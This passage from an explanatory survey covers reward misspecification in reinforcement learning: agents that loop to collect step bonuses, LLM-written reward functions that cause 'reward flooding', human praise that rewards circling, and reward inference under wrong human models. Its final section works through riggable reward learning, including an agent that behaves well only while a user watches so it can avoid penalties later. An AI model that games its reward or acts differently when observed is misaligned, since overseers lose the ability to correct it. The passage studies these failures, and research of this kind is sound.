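Booth and colleagues also found that 68 percent of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy placements had overfitted their reward, fitting it too closely to one algorithm or its settings. The researchers repeated the training with each person's rewards using three standard algorithms, and counted a case as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the submitted one by a wide margin with any of the three. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger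 per episode with one algorithm, and submitted one that gave 0.2.

This test leaves out the algorithm the participant had used, so it cannot distinguish a reward tuned to that algorithm from one that was simply a bad choice. The computer experiments are better evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked them by the agents' true performance during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One reward gave about 6 steps without hunger per episode at 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. An editor who sees an agent fail may therefore rewrite the reward when the discount factor was the problem.

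### A bonus for walking

Wang and colleagues had a language model edit the reward. One of their tasks was DoorKey-8×8, a MiniGrid environment in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. By default, MiniGrid rewards only success, so the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python code that added rewards along the way.

One of its functions added 0.02 points for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task in only about 5 percent of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, because small repeated bonuses outweigh the reward for finishing.

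Each forward step earns a bonus of 0.02 points, so 50 forward steps match the maximum reward of 1 point for reaching the goal. Suppose an episode can last 640 steps and an efficient agent reaches the goal in 30, 20 of them forward. It earns 0.96 points for the goal and 0.40 in bonuses, or 1.36 in total. An agent that never reaches the goal exceeds this total after 68 forward steps. If it alternates forward steps with turns, it circles the same four cells for the whole episode, takes 320 forward steps and earns 6.4 points.

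Discounting narrows the gap between looping and finishing the task. At γ = 0.99, which Wang and colleagues used, finishing is worth about 1.06 and the four-cell loop about 1.00. An eight-cell loop is still worth more than finishing, about 1.34, because it takes two forward steps for each turn. The agent also discovers the bonus on its first forward step, long before it finds the key, so it may never learn that finishing earns a reward.

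The turning agent had the opposite incentive for movement and also ended up in a loop.

| | Turning grid | DoorKey-8×8 with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Forward step | −1 | +0.02 |
| Turn | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | Turning on the spot | Walking round four cells |
| Undiscounted return of the loop | 0 | 6.4 |
| Undiscounted return for finishing | −7 | 1.36 |

In both cases, the agent can earn more points by repeating something until time runs out than by finishing. Subtracting points for every action prevents this, but making movement more or less attractive does not.

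Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, makes a similar comparison for a plain grid. A penalty of 1 point for every action until the agent reaches the goal makes the fastest route best, whereas a bonus of 1 point for each action towards the goal rewards stepping away and coming back. Knox's agent moves directly in all four directions, so a penalty for movement applies to every action. In the turning grid, it applies to only half of the actions.

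### Short runs, warnings and new code

Wang and colleagues' correction repeats a short cycle:

1. The language model writes a reward function from a description of the task.
2. A new agent trains on it for 500 episodes.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95 percent of the time, the cycle stops. Otherwise, a program checks the results for signs of known faults.
4. The language model receives its old code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings and a fixed list of common errors. It then rewrites the function.

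After at most three revisions, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes on the final version. The program warns of reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20 percent. The circling agent meets both conditions, because 25 forward steps earn 0.5 points. The program also warns that the added rewards may be too weak if both numbers are below 0.1. A check for stalled learning needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in these short runs.

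In the example that Wang and colleagues print in full, the first reward function gave 0.2 points for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The agent succeeded 29 percent of the time. The language model then replaced the holding bonus with a reward for progress across the grid, which raised success to 67 percent. After further changes, the final agent reached 99 percent.

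However, 29 percent is above both published thresholds, so none of the warnings should have appeared in this example. The language model still had the fixed list, whose first item was an instruction not to add bonuses for each step.

The table gives average success rates over the last 100 episodes of ten runs. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and pick up an object in a locked room. In LavaGap, it has to get through a gap in a strip of lava.

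| Task | No added reward | First draft | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Extra training does not explain the gains in DoorKey and KeyCorridor. Agents without added rewards, trained for as many episodes as the whole revision process used, succeeded only 4.7 percent of the time in DoorKey and 12.9 percent in KeyCorridor.

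The part played by the diagnosis is much less clear. Wang and colleagues ran the revisions again with less information for the language model.

| Information besides the old code | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the fixed list of errors | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus the list and any warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list alone recovers about two thirds of the difference in DoorKey and almost four fifths in KeyCorridor. The remaining differences could be due to chance. A designer could also give the list before the first draft, but the first drafts in the main comparison were written without it.

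Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test with three language models on both tasks. Each model received the same advice and a complete description of the environment before writing its first draft, and the test measured what revision added. The effect of revision on success ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7. Five of the six changes were gains, but none remained statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons. Each comparison used ten pairs of runs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first drafts for DoorKey already led to 99.5 percent success, which left almost no room for improvement.

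Searching among several drafts may work just as well as revision with warnings. One method wrote and tested two reward functions, selected one by its results, tested two revisions and trained the final agent on the best function. With the same number of language-model calls and training episodes, it reached 98.4 percent in DoorKey and 61.7 percent in KeyCorridor, while revision with warnings reached 94.6 and 46.5 percent in the matching runs. These differences could also be due to chance.

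LavaGap shows that adding rewards to a task the agent is already learning can make it perform worse. The first drafts lowered the success rate by 26 points, and revision recovered all but 10 of them. The remaining gap is within the variation between runs, so the revised rewards may have been no worse than the original, but they didn't improve on it. The success rate also gave the language model little information to guide its revisions, because it counts walking into lava and running out of time as the same failure.

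Reward-hacking warnings can also mislead the language model that edits the reward. In a small test with three runs, KeyCorridor success was 71 percent with the warning and 100 percent without it. The simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking after every short run. In response, the language model kept deleting useful parts of the reward.

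### Cancelling a bonus automatically

If the designer trusts one part of the reward, an algorithm can adjust the rest. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid where reaching the goal gives the agent 100 points and ends the episode. Entering the centre gives a bonus of 50 points, meant to guide the agent towards the goal. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards learns to loop around the centre.

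Stepping out of the centre and back in takes two steps and earns another 50 points, so two returns earn as much as the 100-point goal. At γ = 0.99, repeating this for ever is worth about 2,500 points. The designer would have to cut the bonus to about 2 points to make the goal the better choice, which is hard to guess when the bonus is only half the goal's reward.

Gupta and colleagues separate the primary reward, here the 100 points for the goal, from the auxiliary reward, here the bonus. They then train the agent on a blend:

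blended reward = φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) × primary reward + φ₃(s) × auxiliary reward

The three φ functions are weights that can differ from state to state. The algorithm's inner level trains a policy on the blend. Its outer level estimates how a small change in the weights would affect that policy, and adjusts the weights so that the policy earns more primary reward. It also favours blends that work with a low discount factor, because these give the agent useful feedback sooner.

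In the grid, the algorithm learned to penalise entering the centre, and the agent stopped circling. The algorithm also coped with a misleading bonus in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The bonus rewarded the agent for copying a bad policy, but agents trained on the learned blend scored 475.5 on average, compared with 9.0 for those trained on the plain sum. With a helpful bonus, the blend scored 487.2 and the plain sum 498.9, so the blend kept most of the benefit.

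The same idea could get the turning agent moving. Suppose the point for reaching the goal is the primary reward, and the step penalties are the auxiliary reward, with a single weight w. The trip then returns 1 − 8w, which is better than turning for 0 points if w is below 0.125. The outer level could increase the primary reward by lowering w that far, because only an agent that reaches the goal earns any.

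If the designer declared the whole original formula to be primary, though, the algorithm would have nothing to correct, since turning in circles is the best policy for that formula. Even with the goal alone as primary, an agent that turned ten circles first would earn the same primary reward as one that went straight to the goal, because Gupta and colleagues do not discount rewards at the outer level. The algorithm can cancel a bonus that interferes with the primary reward, but it has no information about a penalty that the primary reward leaves out.

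### What the editor needs to see

A success rate has the same limitation. If the designer of the turning grid raises the goal reward to 10, the direct trip and the trip that starts with ten circles both return 2 points and both count as successes. The delivery robot that tramples the flowers also completes every delivery. Someone who sees only success rates and average rewards has no reason to edit either reward function.

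Showing how many points come from each term of the reward would expose the walking bonus, because nearly all of the circling agent's points come from that one line of code. It would not expose a missing penalty, because there is no term for it in the code. To find a missing penalty, the editor needs to see what the agent did, including behaviour the reward does not measure. A count of turns would be enough in the grid, but only someone who already suspected turning would ask for it, whereas an editor can watch a recording without knowing what to look for.

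*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model such recordings indirectly, through a second model that watches videos of each trained robot and describes what is wrong. The paper's example is a four-legged robot that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. It earns a high reward for moving forward, so the training statistics may look fine. The system stores the second model's descriptions with the reward code, so that it can return to an earlier version if an edit makes things worse.

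People preferred the resulting behaviour to that of other methods in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, a modest advantage that is hardly any at the lower end. The methods also differed in ways other than their use of video, so these figures do not measure how much the video helped.

An editor also cannot tell from a recording of one agent whether a new formula will be better. Knox recommends comparing the returns of trajectories that everyone would rank the same way. For example, a car that stays parked is better than one that crashes halfway to its destination. But if each stretch of progress earns 1 point and a crash loses 1 point, a car that crashes after four stretches scores 3 and the parked car scores 0. Of nine published reward functions for self-driving cars that allowed this check, seven gave the crash a higher return. The check takes a few minutes and requires no training.

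Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison into a score. A person ranks several trajectories, and the score measures how well the returns reproduce that order:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ordering matches the reward's, and Q is the number on which the two orderings conflict. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ordering, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means the orderings fully agree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

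In the turning grid, with a limit of 50 steps and no discounting, an agent could make the trip directly, make it with ten circles, or turn throughout. A person would presumably rank these three runs in that order, from best to worst.

| Reward | Order by return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As written | Turning, then both trips tied | −0.82 |
| Goal pays 10 | Both trips tied, then turning | 0.82 |
| Turns cost 0.2 | Direct trip, turning, trip with circles | 0.33 |
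| Turns cost 1 | Direct trip, trip with circles, turning | 1 |

The tie in the second row shows that the reward lacks a penalty for turns, because the two trips differ only in their turns and the person prefers one of them. The score alone would be a poor guide to fixing this. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per turn makes the direct trip the best policy, but this change scores lower than increasing the goal reward, which still lets the agent waste time. An editor therefore also needs to see which runs the reward ranks in the wrong order.

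Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty. Each had to choose the better of two reward functions, using an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories with video clips. They chose correctly 65 percent of the time without the score, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent with both the score and a chart of the two rankings. The study was small, and participants did not have to write a reward themselves. The expert ranking also came from the task's true measure, so it contained no human errors. Participants had the videos and formulas even without the score, so the improvement came from seeing how the two rankings compared.

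The ranking only helps if the trajectories differ in ways that reveal the reward's fault. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using a varied set, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards. Ten recordings of the turning agent would all look alike, and runs with the food and water in adjacent corners would not reveal what was wrong with participant 23's reward. In the six-cell garden, the editor needs one run through the flowers and one around them.

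The editor also needs a way to express the missing penalty in code. The reward functions in Wang and colleagues' study receive the agent's position, what it is carrying and a few other facts about each step. A language model that had seen the trampled flowers on video could make the function subtract points for entering the cell where they were. In a garden with the flower bed somewhere else, the penalty would apply to the wrong cell unless someone also gave the function the flowers' location.

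## When human feedback itself rewards going in circles

A person who cannot write a penalty in code could instead train the agent on their own feedback, praising each good step and scolding each bad one. But people who praise progress can easily end up rewarding an agent more for repeating part of a task than for finishing it.

### Training a dog to walk round a garden

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid. Each dog starts in the bottom left cell and should follow a path two cells up and then two cells right to a house in the top right cell. It should stay out of the other four cells, which are a garden.

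Each participant saw 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move in the grid. After each move, they set a slider between −1 (a mild electric shock) and +1 (a few treats). Scolding counted as −0.5, doing nothing as 0 and praise as +0.5.

The researchers then added up each person's feedback along a six-step loop: up, up, right, down into the garden, down again, and left to the starting cell. The total averaged 1.20 points and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog trying to maximise its points could therefore walk round the loop for ever and never enter the house.

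Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one. The first three steps of the loop are correct and earn 3 points. The next two steps, into and through the garden, lose 2. The last step earns 1 point because leaving the garden is correct. The whole loop therefore earns 2 points. Going straight to the house earns 4 points and ends the episode, so a dog that walks the loop once first earns 6.

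Seventeen people gave roughly this kind of feedback. Another 17 praised any step along the path, even away from the house, so a dog could collect points by walking back and forth. Most of these people had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so they had not simply misunderstood it. About nine in ten participants also said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback. They apparently knew that praise could outweigh scolding, but did not take this into account when they trained the dogs.

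### How much a step back has to lose

Walking back and forth is the simplest loop. Suppose each step towards the house earns 1 point, including the last one, and a step back loses p points. A dog next to the house can enter it for 1 point. If it steps back, returns and then enters, it gets −p + γ + γ². This is the better choice when

γ + γ² > 1 + p

| Feedback for a step back | Points per lap of two steps | Dog delays entering if γ is above |
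|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| −1 | 0 | Never |

A penalty as large as the praise stops this loop, but not a loop through the garden. From the cell next to the house, the dog can step down into the garden, left onto the path, up and right. If leaving the garden earns praise, this lap loses 1 point and earns 3, and it is worth walking when γ is above about 0.74. For the lap not to be worth walking at any γ, the step into the garden would have to lose at least 3 points, more than the slider allowed.

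The trainer could also give less praise along the way, or none until the dog reaches the house. Either way, the total reward for a lap must not be positive. Potential-based shaping guarantees this when rewards are not discounted, but a person who judges one move at a time has no reason to check the total.

### Whether trainers notice the loop

Ho and colleagues tested whether people stop praising individual steps once a dog knows the way. In their study, 37 people each trained a virtual dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it got. It walked the route perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the six-step loop on day eight. The loop still earned 0.67 points on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

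*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a 2019 article by the same group (Ho, Cushman and colleagues), reports a longer version. People reduced their praise, but slowly. After seven perfect days, the average for the loop had fallen to 0.19 points, not significantly different from zero, while the three correct steps before the house still earned about 0.43 points each.

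The dogs in these experiments ignored the feedback. In three further experiments, 540 people trained programs that learned from it. The programs appeared on screen as dogs or as a child. Four of the six programs chose actions to collect as much reward as possible. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which actions the trainer considered correct. Training lasted ten simulated days of up to ten steps each.

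People taught both kinds of program to stay on the path, but the programs that inferred the correct actions were the only ones that consistently learned to enter the house. The others collected praise along the way instead. Trainers did not praise these programs less as a result. In one experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead, which were especially good at exploiting the praise.

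The task could be learned, since simulated trainers that gave a large reward for entering the house, and otherwise only punished mistakes, taught it to all six programs. But real trainers saw at most 100 moves, and with more time they might have noticed the loop and changed their feedback. The 2026 robot-arm studies by Anand and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues do not test this, because their participants gave labels, demonstrations or comparisons instead of praising each step.

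### Looking only one step ahead

An agent that ignores future rewards has no reason to walk in circles for them. TAMER, Knox and Stone's method for training agents by hand, learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This amounts to a discount factor of 0. A dog next to the house would enter, because it would predict +1 for entering and −0.5 for stepping back.

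In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) investigated how heavily agents trained on human reward should discount future rewards in tasks that end at a goal. They observed that people tend to give more positive than negative feedback, so an agent that values future rewards can often earn more by going in circles than by finishing. They call this the "positive circuits" problem. Their experiments indicated that heavy discounting is necessary in these tasks.

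The disadvantage of γ = 0 is that the agent needs feedback on every kind of decision. If the trainer gives only a single point for entering the house, the agent has no reason to prefer any of the first three steps. With γ = 0.9, it would value them at 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9 points, so it could work out the route itself. A short-sighted agent therefore needs praise for intermediate steps, which is the same praise that lets other agents gain reward by going in circles. If the trainer praises every step on the path equally, the short-sighted agent also can't tell which direction to go, because it predicts the same feedback for forward and backward steps.

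Another solution is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. Suppose the dog immediately returns to the start each time it enters the house. With full praise for correct steps, the direct route earns 4 points every four steps, or 1 per step. If a step back loses half a point, walking back and forth earns 0.25 per step. The four-step lap through the garden earns 0.5 per step. A dog that looks far ahead should now keep going to the house.

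In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) used VI-TAMER, a version of their method that values future rewards, on continuing tasks of this kind. It learned successfully from human trainers, but positive feedback caused problems again when the agent updated its estimates mostly for nearby states. Such an agent may settle for nearby praise before it learns what lies beyond the goal.

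### Three readings of a mark against turning

The loops arise because the agent treats feedback as points to collect. ITERS also adds a person's marks to the reward, but as penalties. If a person marks four turns in a row as unwanted, the agent loses points every time it repeats that pattern.

COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues presented in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), instead reads feedback as a comment on the agent's current policy. A positive signal means that the action was better than what the agent usually does. The formal name for this difference is the advantage:

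A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the return it can expect from s under its current policy. Negative feedback on four turns would make the agent less likely to repeat them. It would not create a lasting penalty or reward, so the agent could not gain anything by repeating a loop.

Under this reading, praise should fade as the agent improves. Suppose stepping forward is worth 7 points more than turning. If the agent turns 90 percent of the time, a forward step is 6.3 points better than its average and a turn is 0.7 points worse. If it always steps forward, a forward step equals its average, so the advantage is 0. The dog trainers reduced their praise but still gave about 0.43 points per correct step after seven perfect days, so advantage only partly describes their feedback.

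The programs that learned best in the experiments by Ho and colleagues read feedback as a message about the right action. They start with a set of policies the trainer might want and use Bayes' rule to favour those that fit the feedback:

P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | policy) × P(policy)

In the turning grid, a policy must choose between stepping and turning for each of the four directions in a cell, which gives 16 combinations. A mark against four turns rules out only the combination in which turning is right in all four directions. For any given direction, stepping forward is right in 8 of the remaining 15 combinations, so the probability that it is right rises from 50 to 53 percent.

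A program that always takes the more probable action would therefore step forward whichever way it was facing. If it applied the same conclusion to every cell, it would walk from the bottom left corner to the top left one and push against the wall. Reading the mark correctly prevents a loop of praise, but the mark contains very little information about where to go, so the program would need further feedback, such as praise for turning towards the goal.

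The absence of feedback can also be informative, but its meaning depends on the trainer. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) therefore developed algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account. In ITERS, an unmarked trajectory would presumably mean that the user had no objection, whereas silence from someone who only praises good behaviour could mean disapproval.

People also seem to expect others to read punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment to work as well when it communicates disapproval at no cost to the recipient as when it imposes a cost.

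### What else the person could have chosen

To interpret feedback as evidence, a robot also needs to know what other feedback the person could have given. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they did not notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

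The choice set is the set of options the person considered. The usual model assumes that the person chooses option c with probability

P(c | reward) = exp(β × return of c) / Σ exp(β × return of each option)

An error in the choice set changes the sum in the denominator and can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose a person knows two routes, one through four lava cells and one through five, and shows the robot the first. The robot starts with even odds that each lava cell is worth −1 or +1 point, and β is 1. If the robot knows about both routes, it assigns a 73 percent probability to lava being bad.

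Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the person was choosing between routes with four, two and no lava cells. The person then seems to have picked the route with the most lava, so the robot assigns a 98 percent probability to lava being good. If the robot assumes the five-cell route was also available, this falls only to 94 percent.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own choice set, and the robot inferred the reward using a different set. The researchers measured how much true return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the correct set. They ran 24 tests for each of five kinds of error.

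The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so an error often made no difference to the robot's route. The average loss was also close to zero when the person's set included the best demonstration, except for the kind of error in the lava example, where the robot assumed the person had better options but also overlooked some of the worse ones. That kind had an average loss of 2.06 points and a maximum of 24.7.

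Some errors even helped. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. For example, if using one set in place of the other loses 2 points, the reverse error gains 2. They suggest that robots should generally assume a large choice set, which makes them less likely to overlook options worse than the one the person chose.

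In a fifth grid, they gave the simulated person a more realistic bias. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an end. All of these routes crossed lava, but the robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava and ended elsewhere. This lowered the true return by 0.67 points.

The same problem can affect marks on recordings. If a user stops watching after three of ten recordings, a robot that assumes they watched all ten will treat the other seven as approved. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) propose that a description of the situation in which a person gives feedback should include the person's knowledge and exhaustion. This could help a robot tell approval from inattention.

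### When a small error becomes a large one

Because no model of a person will be exactly right, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and those the model predicts.

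Their first theorem shows that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have a true reward very different from the one the robot infers. The squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half its largest possible value.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on an unknown parameter θ. Small numbers earn more if θ is near 0, and large numbers earn more if it is near 1. The robot sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is near 0, this person greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers around 1. This bias accounts for the only choice the robot saw, even though the range can be so narrow that the bias hardly changes the person's behaviour overall.

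Such a person is unlikely to exist, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions in the data. The second theorem rules out these cases by requiring the probability of each action to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, as the parameters move away from the values that best explain an action, the action must become steadily less likely. The average error then satisfies

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

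where c measures how sharply the fit worsens. With a divergence of 0.01 and c = 0.5, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of 0.2. With c = 0.005, the limit is 4, or an error of 2, although the model of the person is just as accurate.

The argument is simplest with unlimited data, where the inferred reward fits the person's behaviour at least as well as the true reward does under the same model. The true reward's fit falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the divergence, so the inferred reward's fit can be better by at most that amount. If the fit worsens quickly as the reward moves away from the best-fitting one, the true reward must be close to the inferred one.

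A small modelling error can therefore cause a large reward error when very different rewards explain the behaviour almost equally well. Alice's robot is the extreme case because every lava weight fits her choices equally well, so c is 0 and the theorem gives no limit on the reward error.

A simple task can also violate the condition. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If the robot sees the person move up, the reward could be in either range, and a slight error in the model could lead the robot to infer the wrong one.

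Their experiments were more encouraging. In three grids of 8 by 4 cells, the agent could reach a nearby waypoint worth 1 or a more distant goal worth 3, and it moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Simulated people either underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards. The robot had no information about these biases and had to infer the value of the goal.

Such a bias can mislead the robot. Suppose both places give a reward at every step after arrival, the goal's reward is three times the waypoint's, the goal is five steps farther away, and nothing goes wrong on the way. With γ = 0.98, going to the goal is worth 3 × 0.98⁵ = 2.71 times as much as stopping at the waypoint. With γ = 0.8, the ratio is 0.98, so a short-sighted person would stop at the waypoint. A robot that assumes γ = 0.98 would then conclude that the goal's reward is at most about 1.1 times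 the waypoint's.

In the experiments, a larger divergence led to a larger reward error, but small divergences did not make the error jump suddenly. Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the robot's model more like these players, the robot's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

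Each task's reward had only one unknown number, and the researchers chose tasks in which that number clearly affected behaviour. A reward with dozens of weights is more likely to include some that hardly affect the demonstrations. The results are therefore good evidence that better models of people help, but weaker evidence that an approximate model is safe for complicated rewards.

Cautious planning can also magnify errors in feedback. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study agents that learn from comparisons an adversary may have reversed, and that maximise the average return of their worst runs. If the agent considers only the worst 10 percent of runs, an error in the reward of one of those runs can count up to ten times as much as in an average over all runs. Their method gives less weight to comparisons about behaviour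 whose reward is still uncertain, where a false comparison could do the most damage.

### When the agent can influence its feedback

An agent that learns its reward while acting may be able to influence what people tell it. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as their reward function. The child gets 10 points if the answer is "banker" and 1 point if it is "doctor", because being a banker is the easier way to earn reward.

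If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking the mother is the better choice. The child learns nothing from the answer and has chosen the easier reward. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn.

An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is worse than an alternative under every possible reward function. Suppose asking the mother takes extra effort and lowers the score by 2 points in either career. Asking her then gives 8 points instead of 10 under the banker's reward, and −1 instead of 1 under the doctor's. Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child compares 8 points as a banker with 1 point as a doctor and asks the mother.

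A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the expected reward function, but the agent may still be able to manipulate such a process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to earn a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent now earns its point when its own side loses, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

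The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal it. For example, if the parents always agree, it does not matter which one the child asks. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by using the reward function the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed policy.

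The turning agent could exploit a riggable process if it planned across several rounds of feedback. Suppose a user watches ten runs and then leaves, and the marks the agent would get for turning in those runs are enough to make walking to the goal the better choice afterwards. If the agent turns while the user watches, it gets 0 points for those runs and then −7 for each later trip to the goal. If it walks to the goal instead, it loses 70 points over the ten runs but gets no marks, so it can turn without a penalty from then on. Walking to the goal while the user watches is the better strategy if more than ten runs follow.

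ITERS does not give its agent this incentive, because each round of training uses only the current reward, without accounting for how the user's next marks will change it. An agent that learned continuously from the same person could have it. The person's feedback would be harder to exploit if they watched runs chosen at random and the agent could not tell which ones.
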